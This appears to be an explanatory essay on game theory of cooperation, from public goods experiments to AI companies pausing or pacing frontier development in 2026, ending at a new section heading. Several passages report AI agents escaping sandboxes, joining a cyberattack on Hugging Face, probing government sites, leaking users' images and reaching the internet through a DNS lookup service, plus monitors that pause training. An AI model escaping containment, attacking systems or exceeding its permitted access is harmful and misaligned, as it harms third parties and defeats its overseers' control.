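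Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, studied 44 students in Zurich who played a public goods game once, in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens, and every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each member of the group. The students filled in a table with how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. Their answers affected how much real money they earned, and because they played only once, they could not be trying to build a reputation.

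Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. 30% gave nothing, no matter what the others gave. About 14% roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. Only four students matched the others exactly, and most of the conditional cooperators tended to give somewhat less than the others' average.

Small shortfalls can unravel cooperation if the game is repeated. A group might have one free rider and three members who each give 90% of what the rest of the group averaged in the previous round. If those three begin by giving 10 tokens each, they give 6 in the next round, then 3.6, then about 2.2. Without the free rider, their contributions would fall by only 10% per round. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) attributes the usual decline in repeated public goods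 experiments to this kind of imperfect matching.

In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Clark and Sefton (2001), in *The Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested students in Britain and the United States and found that the first player's choice was the most important influence on whether the second cooperated. But cooperation declined as people played more games, and second players matched a cooperative move less often when doing so cost them more. Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022), in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, had people play eight such games with different payoffs. Few second players matched the first player's move in all eight, and most changed their strategy with the payoffs. A rival that matches a concession when it has little to lose by doing so may therefore not match one when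 it has more to lose.

### When leading pays

Whether a leader gains by contributing depends on how many followers respond. In the Zurich game, a leader who gave all 20 tokens would get 8 back. If nobody would otherwise contribute, the leader would need the other three players to add 30 tokens in total to break even. They would add that much on average if half of all followers matched the leader fully and the rest gave nothing. Most conditional cooperators gave less than a full match, so a leader who depended on them alone would probably lose slightly, while any free riders would gain.

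The prospect of future rounds gives followers a selfish reason to match a first mover's cooperation. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), combined data from many experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas with no fixed end. People cooperated more when cooperation could be an equilibrium, but that alone did not guarantee that they would cooperate. They cooperated less when they stood to lose more from a partner's defection. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, an experiment by the same economists, cooperation fell to low levels as people gained experience in games where it could not be an equilibrium.

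*The Effect of Sequentiality on Cooperation in Repeated Games* (Ghidoni and Suetens, 2022) tested what happens when one player moves first in every round. In Valencia, 540 participants each played 50 repeated games. A player earned 50 for defecting alone, 25 if both defected, and 12 for cooperating alone. Mutual cooperation earned each player 32, 40 or 48, and the chance of another round was 50% or 75%.

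The table shows how confident a selfish player must be that the partner will cooperate conditionally. The fourth column follows from the payoffs, assuming that a leader stops cooperating after one betrayal.

| Reward | Chance of another round | Confidence needed if both move at once | Confidence a leader needs | Effect of having a leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 50% | Never enough | 48% | Little cooperation either way |
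| 40 | 50% | 72% | 30% | About 40 points more cooperation |
| 48 | 50% | 38% | 22% | About 40 points more cooperation |
| 32 | 75% | 81% | 32% | About 40 points more cooperation |
| 40 | 75% | 27% | 18% | No significant difference |
| 48 | 75% | 16% | 12% | Nearly full cooperation either way |

Having a leader helps cooperation because the follower can cooperate without risking betrayal in that round. A leader who expects this has more reason to cooperate too. In the games in the first row, followers cooperated 44% of the time after the leader did, just under the 48% needed to make cooperating better for the leader than defecting. Most leaders in those games would have done better to defect. In the other games, followers reciprocated more often, up to 95% of the time, and leaders usually did better by cooperating.

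Even then, leading was profitable only on average. A leader whose follower defected earned 12 in that round, while the follower earned 50. Ghidoni and Suetens found that a few followers did most of the defecting in the games where cooperation was most attractive, so leaders' earnings depended partly on which follower they met.

Leaders can have more influence if they have some power over followers. In *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments* (2007), Güth, Levati and colleagues let one member of a group contribute to a public good before the others. This raised contributions, especially when the leader could exclude others from the group. It made no significant difference whether one person always led or members took turns. When groups had to choose whether to have a leader, only a minority managed to appoint one, even though groups with leaders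 did much better. Followers still gave less than their leaders. Several other experiments have found that leading by example has little or no effect.

### From the laboratory to companies and states

The stakes in these experiments were small. The race prize was worth £2, and participants in Zurich and Valencia earned around $20 to $25 on average. People matched cooperation less when it cost more, so a company may be less willing to give up a lead worth billions than these results suggest. But a participant who caused a setback lost only a few pounds, and a person facing a real disaster might be more careful.

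Students and Prolific users also decide alone and anonymously. A company's decision involves executives, investors and sometimes a government, who may want different things. Companies can negotiate, sign contracts and let inspectors in, which most of these participants could not do. The experiments offer little evidence on whether these measures would have changed the results.

In the race experiment, the risk fell only on a player who won or tied, so players did not endanger each other, and a player could avoid the risk entirely by losing. Everyone also knew the exact odds. AI companies, by contrast, may share the harm from a catastrophe that a rival causes, and they disagree about how likely one is. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people would hold back more if their choices endangered others, or race harder because they expected to suffer from a rival's disaster anyway.

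Practice may matter most, since the large benefit of having a leader appeared in Valencia only after participants had played several games and learned how others behaved. But in a race to build a decisive technology, the company that slows down first and the rivals deciding whether to follow it may each get only one attempt.

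## What happened when AI companies held back

In the earliest known case of an AI company holding back from this race, Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic disclosed this in March 2023, and *TIME* later reported that the company had feared setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and other companies hurried to release their own chatbots. ChatGPT was already widely known when Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

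OpenAI got the head start that Anthropic had passed up, although nobody can know whether Claude would have been as popular as ChatGPT if it had been released in 2022. Anthropic's decision to wait also had little chance of influencing rivals, because the company didn't announce it at the time. Osgood wanted each conciliatory step announced in advance, since rivals can't respond to a concession they don't know about.

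### Promises to pause

Anthropic made its next attempt publicly in September 2023, when it adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy that set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Rivals later made similar promises. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a blog post from August 2026, reprints a letter in which Senator Bernie Sanders quotes two from 2025. Meta said it would stop developing a model that reached a critical level of risk if it could not reduce the danger. OpenAI said it would "halt further development" at its own critical threshold until strong safeguards were in place. A first mover hopes for this kind of response, but Anthropic's example was not the only cause. At a summit in Seoul in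 2024, 16 companies had promised governments that they would publish such policies. A promise to stop at a threshold also requires little of a company until it reaches that threshold.

Anthropic and OpenAI both made their safeguards partly conditional on what competitors did. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework, under which it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, then acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

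These clauses are conditional promises that let a company hold back less if others do. In the earlier matching game with ten actors, the one least willing to hold back determined how much restraint there was, and the least careful developer could have a similar effect under these clauses. The clauses might deter a developer that fears the others would follow its lead, but not one that doubts the danger. Each company would also judge for itself whether its own clause applied.

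### Why Anthropic dropped its promise

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it presented as an update based on more than two years of experience. Semafor described the main change more bluntly, reporting that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the automatic pause with recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, published risk reports and outside review. *TIME* reported that Anthropic kept one conditional promise, to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

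Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. The risk of catastrophe depends on what every leading developer does, so a company that paused alone would fall behind without removing the danger. In a passage of the policy quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic argues that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe than if they had kept going.

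The collective action problem is not enough to show that a lone pause would increase the danger. In Gan's model, a company that almost stopped its capability research ended up much worse off but made everyone safer, even though its two rivals kept racing. A lone pause would increase the danger only if the company that pauses is more careful than its rivals, or if its safety research depends on staying at the frontier and helps others enough to outweigh the danger its own models add. Both conditions are plausible for Anthropic, but every company in a race is inclined to believe them about itself.

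Critics objected that the new arrangements do not stop a company from publishing an alarming risk report and then training its next model, and said the same was true of the other leading developers. Chris Painter of METR told *TIME* that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Defenders of the change replied that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had said so.

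If that defence is correct, the 2023 promise was never a commitment in the game-theoretic sense, because Anthropic had kept the option it appeared to give up. It also never paused under the promise, as far as the public record shows. The period from 2023 to 2026 is therefore not evidence of how rivals would respond to a company that had really bound itself.

### A customer that punished restraint

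Later that week, Anthropic lost business by refusing to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which cites Axios. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for the department's classified networks.

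This is the clearest case in the record of a company losing out through restraint while a rival profits. In the prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's position corresponds to the payoff S. But the dispute was about how a customer could use a finished model, which does not directly affect how fast anyone develops the next one. Besides switching suppliers, the customer punished Anthropic with the label. Accounts differ on how much OpenAI conceded. Atlas Daily wrote that the deal left room for surveillance of US citizens, while Altman said it ruled out mass domestic surveillance.

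### The summer of 2026

OpenAI was the first leading company to stop training, and it did so because of an accident. On 20 July 2026, it discovered that thousands of its AI agents had broken out of their sandbox, a test environment isolated from the internet. Hundreds of them had taken part in a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused training for two weeks (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*) and moved resources to safety work (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*).

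No leading rival is known to have paused in response, though Anthropic's security work was similar in some ways to OpenAI's. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had new monitoring tools that alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and trigger a pause if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic had built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts and ends the task. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, but that began in April, so OpenAI's accident can't have been the reason.

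The "Pacing the Frontier" statement appeared about a week after the discovery. According to The AI Daily Brief, its signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Signing did not slow any company down, and because people at rival companies signed together, none of them had to speak out alone. The statement was mainly useful for showing each company that senior people at the others were also worried. That helps because a company that wrongly thinks its rivals see no danger may race when it would rather not, as in the earlier examples of mistaken beliefs.

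The signers' goal was also quite modest. Dean Ball, one of them, said he had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than the current one. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving went much further, and thought the danger was already great enough that nobody should be doing capability research at a leading company. He did not see this as a prisoner's dilemma, because if one company stopped, it would be easier for others to stop. *The Pacing of the Frontier* did not go as far as Irving, but its author disagreed with him much less confidently than two weeks earlier.

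Senator Sanders told the companies in his letter that it was time to keep their promises. By then, OpenAI had invoked its critical threshold for a model called Astra and locked the model down. It had promised to halt until it had strong safeguards, but it also decided when those safeguards were strong enough. *The Pacing of the Frontier* reports that the company had no interest in an extended pause and that Altman still meant to release Astra soon.

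### Amodei's essay and the replies

By September, Amodei had concluded that investing in safety was no longer enough and that capabilities had to advance more slowly. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. METR's study of Anthropic later supported this. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

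He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have learned little from the weak models available then. But current models offered plenty to study, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step of Amodei's plan, access for outside evaluators, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of other leading companies. The second step, common limits on speed, depended on other companies, and the essay set no speed limit for Anthropic alone. Anthropic was therefore moving first on inspection, which is much less risky for it than slowing down would be.

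The replies came within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the times.

| 12 September, US Eastern time | Who | Response | New commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00 | Amodei | Published the essay | Outside evaluators at Anthropic |
| About 11:00 | Elon Musk, head of SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | None |
| 12:30 | Sam Altman | Agreed on the need to pace | Outside evaluators at OpenAI |
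| 19:00 | Demis Hassabis | Called the direction correct | None |

Altman's promise to match Anthropic's commitment is the best example in the record of one company following another. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, says Anthropic was offering its evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found. OpenAI's first pilots were narrower, so they only partly matched Anthropic's offer.

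The speed of the replies suggests that Amodei was not the only cause. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion inside OpenAI for weeks. Pachocki had already said that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns until companies agreed on shared standards, in a statement that *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted on 6 September. The companies had all watched the same accident and might have moved in the same direction without the essay, which may have mattered mostly because its publication gave them an occasion to speak at the same time.

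### How far the lead over China limits pacing

Amodei's plan limited how far American companies could slow down. He wrote that if they slowed by more than their lead over Chinese companies, projects in China that were not slowing down would pull ahead.

That limit depends on how fast Chinese companies would advance if American ones slowed. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the progress China makes with its own chips, talent and data from the progress it takes from the United States. Sources of the second kind include smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). The AI Futures Project likewise expects an American slowdown to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal.

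Suppose China is eight months behind, and American companies work at half speed for a year, making six months' worth of progress. If Chinese companies keep going at full speed, they make 12 months' worth and cut the gap to two months. But if half of Chinese progress depends on American progress and slows with it, they make only nine months' worth, and the gap is still five months.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks that computing power matters more than a lead in months. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI takes over more of the research, that computing power provides more AI researchers and more experiments, so a country that has paced itself could speed up again. His argument would be weaker if export controls failed, or if China pooled its computing power and American companies could not. Anthropic had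 been less reassuring in May, when it described a substantial American lead in computing power but said Chinese models were not far behind.

The second step of the plan also needed a willing government. In late September President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information on the dangers of AI. He then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

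### OpenAI stops again

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send queries to a public chatbot. It used the service that looks up websites' numerical addresses, which OpenAI had left within the agent's reach. The company disclosed the escape five days later and paused training of its most advanced models. It also stopped running its most capable models until it had hardened its systems. Kahn notes that this was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since tightening its security in August.

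OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident of additional safeguards, and Condon reports that it expected to have to "hit pause" again. On 28 September it also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence in completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

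OpenAI had selfish reasons to hold back. Its agents had attacked other organisations' systems, behaved in unexpected ways on government websites and leaked users' private images. More incidents could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. Much of the danger was therefore no longer a hazard externality, because OpenAI could expect to bear the consequences itself. A company that stops under those conditions might still race when the danger falls mainly on others. OpenAI's rivals could also treat the pauses as repairs that only OpenAI needed, although Amodei had urged every company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own.

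### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay, announced on 30 November, was different because no accident prompted it. The company put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers someone would have to steal to copy the model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

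Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable, Lotz reported. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement.

The AI Futures Project estimated what these measures would achieve. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the medians, which are very uncertain. The last row comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal by two of Lifland’s colleagues.

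| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week pre-training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the takeoff | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
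| Cap of 15% on the compute used for capability research, from January 2027 | The "intelligence explosion" | About a year |

A six-week delay achieves so little in the forecasting model because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can keep improving their methods and use what they have learned when the training run starts in January. A waiting period recurs with every new model and slows the process by which models speed up research. Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low. These figures depend on the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, and the group also campaigns for much stronger limits, including the compute cap in the last row.

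These estimates leave out one benefit Anthropic gave as a reason for the delay. Six weeks of security work could make the model harder to steal, even if dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay on the day of the announcement. They proposed common safety standards that would evolve as systems grew more powerful, and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz mentions no matching delay by OpenAI, which had already stopped twice that year. Rivals had had less than a week to respond by early December.

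### A costly signal?

Whether Anthropic's delay was a costly signal depends on how much of the company's lead it used up. Suppose Anthropic was three months ahead of its closest rival. If all its progress had stopped for the six weeks, the delay would have used up half that lead. If the delay set it back by only two or three days, it used up about 3%. Many companies would give up that much for good publicity and a chance to shape the law.

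Readers of StanislavKrym's post on LessWrong disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. One wondered whether it had simply finished pre-training one generation of models and would use the delay for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that such a public claim would be risky to fake, because an employee could expose it. A third said that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, and that OpenAI's own problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much. If so, Anthropic could delay without losing much ground to OpenAI.

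The third reader also thought that a sincere company might want everyone to slow down but refuse to stop alone because it trusts itself more than its rivals, which is also the reason behind Tan's saviour premium. A company with no concern for safety could take the same public position, so the position is not evidence of sincerity.

Another commenter did not expect Amodei to fake a pause until perhaps the last few months before superintelligence, because doing so earlier would ruin Anthropic's reputation for a small gain. Building trust in small steps is weak against this strategy, since a company can cooperate while defecting would gain it little and then defect when it can win outright. Good conduct in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of what a company will do at that point.

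The 14-day wait could become a better signal than the delay because Anthropic gives up more with each model, and METR's staff inside the company could check whether it was keeping to the wait. But Anthropic called the wait an experiment and can end it at any time.

### The race to the top

Amodei argues that one company's restraint can spread through a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice and competition pushes others to copy it. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

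When a safety practice attracts staff or customers, a company loses less by adopting it alone and may even gain. Companies' choices then become strategic complements. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators fits this account, as do the safety policies that companies published after 2023. Slowing down fits it less well. Some recruits may admire a company for it, but many researchers want to work on the most capable models, and customers want to use them. In February Anthropic itself had argued that a company would lose too much by pausing alone, which implies that the race to the top does not extend to slowing down.

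Amodei concedes that Anthropic's lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad trade, because Anthropic's example leads rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, which he thinks are still woefully inadequate. Since Amodei admits that a company can run the race to the top from second place, Mowshowitz sees less reason for Anthropic to lead. He also doubts the evidence from recruiting, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever it values, and the companies they turned down may get a false impression of what recruits want.

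Amodei and the AI Futures Project also disagree about the goal. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

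### Capture and publicity

Other critics thought the companies were asking for rules that would help them. On the evening Amodei published his September essay, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would prove they wanted "regulatory capture", in which companies control the rules meant to restrain them.

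In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believed Amodei was sincere but noticed that every part of his plan benefited Anthropic. The plan would require rivals to adopt testing that Anthropic already did. Karpf also compared embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. He argued that evaluators who earn a fraction of what the staff around them earn may end up applying for jobs at the company. He added that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Altman, by contrast, said OpenAI would put off its share offering because it had too much safety work to do.

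Anthropic's delay two months later partly answers Sacks's dare, since the company acted before any law required it to, but the answer is weak if the delay was worth only a few days. Some of the legislation Amodei proposed in November is harder to explain as regulatory capture. He wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal government, and AI companies to remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness, both of which a company trying to escape control would normally oppose. Expensive audits could still favor a large company over a small competitor, whatever the motive behind them.

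Slowing down might also save money. Albergotti (2026) suggested in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race to build the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. If that is right, a joint slowdown resembles a cartel's agreement to produce less, and companies could profit from it even if they cared nothing for safety. Their motives would then affect whether they used the extra time to make AI safer more than whether they agreed to slow down.

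### Looking for the penalty

If holding back hurt a company badly, the damage might show in its later products. Reuters had reported that OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Its rivals kept releasing models in the meantime, and Google's Gemini 4 was out by late October. The independent tester Artificial Analysis still ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so OpenAI had evidently kept its place among the leaders.

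OpenAI might have ranked first if it had never paused, or it might have done worse, if the extra work made a persistent but disobedient model more useful. Karpf described Anthropic as winning the race before OpenAI's second pause, so that pause cannot explain how Anthropic got ahead. Models released in October and November depend on training and research from months before, so they are poor evidence of how rivals responded to events in September.

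Anthropic's share price is no easier to interpret. The company went public on 19 November at $83 a share, according to the Associated Press. *Fortune* reported that the price fell below $83 within a week but was about 45% above it on 4 December, four days after Amodei announced the delay. Investors did not abandon the company. They may have judged the delay harmless, welcomed it as a sign of good management, or paid more attention to other news. *Fortune* also reported that OpenAI's revenue growth was stagnating, which alone could have lifted the shares of Anthropic, its main rival. Newly listed shares also swing widely, and a setback of two or three days would be very hard to detect in a price that had moved this much in two weeks.

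## Penalties, subsidies, antitrust law and deterrence

OpenAI and Anthropic held back training in 2026 without any law requiring it, and either could resume whenever it chose. A government can instead make defection so expensive that a company holds back even if it doesn't trust its rivals.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a regulator catches a defector with probability q and fines it F. Defecting then costs qF on average, whatever the rival does. The penalty removes the temptation to exploit a cooperative rival when

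qF > T − R.

A company may still defect because it expects its rival to, unless qF is also greater than exposure, P − S. In the original prisoner's dilemma, where advantage is 2 and exposure is 1, the penalty has these effects:

| Expected penalty qF | Defecting against a cooperator | Defecting against a defector | Game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | Chicken |
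| 2.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 | Cooperating is always best |

To deter a company from defecting, the expected penalty has to exceed what the company would gain, which can be much less than the harm defecting does. In the earlier race for a prize worth 100, hurrying left the two companies worse off by 28 in total, but neither could gain more than 2 from it. An expected penalty slightly above 2 would therefore have stopped both.

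To deter a breach, a fine has to be much larger when a lead is valuable and the breach is hard to prove. If a month's lead were worth $2 billion and the regulator could prove one breach in four, the fine would have to exceed $8 billion. Raising the fine stops working once it exceeds what the company owns. A company may also expect to be too powerful to punish once it has won, and after a catastrophe there may be nobody left to collect the fine. A regulator that can stop a training run in advance avoids these problems.

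American state laws carry much smaller penalties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and a first violation can cost up to $1 million. A company at the revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for a first violation is less than one day's revenue.

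But the act punishes missing disclosures, not speed, so the fine only has to exceed what a company gains by withholding information. Publishing a framework is cheap, so a $1 million fine may be enough to ensure that companies do it. But a company could easily gain more than that by hiding an incident that would drive away customers. California already requires similar frameworks, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). By making dangers more visible, such laws could raise q for any stronger penalty later.

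### When regulation helps developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models when developers in a race would benefit from regulation. The model is the basis of the race experiment with human players described earlier. A Safe developer moves forward one step per round, and an Unsafe one moves s steps. The first to finish wins a prize, and developers who tie share it. A winner that was always Unsafe loses everything with probability p.

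The table shows average earnings per round when s is 1.5, for a prize that would earn a lone Safe developer 100 per round. It leaves out everyday earnings from AI products, which matter little when the prize is large and close.

| Chance of a setback, p | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe | Zone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 0 | 60 | Innovation |
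| 60% | 50 | 60 | 0 | 30 | Dilemma |
| 75% | 50 | 38 | 0 | 19 | Dilemma |
| 90% | 50 | 15 | 0 | 8 | Compliance |

When p is above 1 − 1/s, or 33% here, developers do better if all are Safe. But because they tend to copy whoever earns more, they drift towards Unsafe when p is below 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between these limits the dilemma zone, and it is the only range in which this short race needs regulation. Within it, the game is a prisoner's dilemma up to 67% and a stag hunt above that. With five developers, the same calculation raises the upper limit to about 94%.

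If a regulator imposes an expected penalty of 75 on every Unsafe developer, both developers choose Safe in every row of the table. At a 60% risk, each earns 50 instead of 30. At a 20% risk, each earns 50 instead of 60, which Han and colleagues would count as a harmful effect of regulation.

That loss depends on measuring earnings per round, which makes the same prize count 1.5 times as much when it is won in two thirds of the time. If an earlier prize were worth no more than a later one, two Unsafe developers would share the same prize as two Safe ones but sometimes lose it, so they would never be better off than the Safe pair. An extension of the model spreads setbacks among the competitors, but "social welfare" is still what developers earn, so a level of risk that suits them may be much too high for everyone else.

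Developers in the model cannot solve the problem by retaliating. Starting with Safe and then copying the rival's last move doesn't help in a short race, because an Unsafe rival is already ahead by the time the developer copies it, and will win the prize. In a long race, everyday earnings matter more than the distant prize, so developers choose Safe more readily. They may even be more cautious than is good for them, and Han and colleagues suggest encouraging them to take more risks.

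### Rewards, punishments and voluntary pledges

Competitors can also reward or punish each other. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), Safe developers can slow down an Unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. They can instead speed up a Safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

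In the dilemma zone, punishment usually reduced Unsafe development more than rewards did. It could work even if it slowed the punisher as much as the offender. If both stopped, for example, the Unsafe developer could no longer win the prize. Rewards worked better only when they slowed the giver a lot but sped up the recipient much more.

Punishment can also do damage by suppressing Unsafe development in the innovation zone, where developers as a group gain from taking risks. This happened when punishers gave up little to impose a large loss. Rewards did not have this effect. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and punishment when it is clearly high. But few developers kept giving rewards, because those who did earned less than Safe developers who accepted rewards without giving any. A government that funded the rewards itself would avoid this free riding.

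A regulator that punishes only broken promises does not have to judge the risk. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers that can pledge to be Safe. The pledge takes effect only if both agree. The other developer or an outside institution can punish a developer that breaks its pledge, but nobody punishes one that openly refuses to make it.

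The table above shows why this can work. At a 60% risk, two developers that keep a pledge earn 50 each. If one refuses to pledge, the other is Unsafe too, so the refuser earns 30 instead of the 60 it could have earned against a Safe rival. Breaking the pledge doesn't help either if the punishment cuts the offender's speed from 1.5 steps to 0.5, because its honest partner then wins the race. At a 20% risk, two developers that refuse earn 60 each, so neither has a reason to pledge.

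*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, a 2022 summary of this research, compares the approaches.

| Policy | In the dilemma zone | In the innovation zone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No regulation | Most development is Unsafe | Developers take risks that benefit them |
| Punish all Unsafe development | Less is Unsafe | Punishment can suppress useful risk-taking |
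| Punish only broken pledges | Much less is Unsafe | Developers still take useful risks |

Weak punishment let some developers pledge and then cheat. The model also assumes that developers can see who has pledged and can learn by copying whoever does best, which is a poor way to learn about a disaster that would destroy everyone the first time it happened. Because the model only considers developers in pairs, it doesn't show what happens when several pledge and one refuses. The one that refuses might then take the whole prize, unless the pledge takes effect only if every developer joins.

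### Compute prices and safety subsidies

A government can also change the cost of safety and performance. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that divide their spending between safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster, and performance, which helps them win. Both require computing power, so a tax on it makes both more expensive.

When developers are identical, raising the price of compute makes disaster less likely only if performance grows faster with compute than safety does. Suppose halving a developer's compute cuts its performance by half but its safety by only 30%. The weaker system is then easier to keep safe with the remaining safety work. If safety work needs so much compute that safety falls more than performance does, the same price increase makes disaster more likely. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identified a similar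 danger in a concentrated industry using their race model.

Subsidies can backfire too. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the chance of disaster as small as the government likes, and the most productive developer is often the best one to subsidise. Subsidising a developer that is much more careful than its rivals also usually helps. But if the developer is only somewhat more careful, the subsidy often makes disaster more likely, because it may bring the developer level with its rivals and intensify the race, much as a small gap did in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

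Jensen and colleagues computed these results as equilibria for particular sets of numbers, so the results are better evidence that a plausible policy can fail than of how a given tax would work. A subsidy large enough to end the race would also give one company enormous power.

### The White House accord

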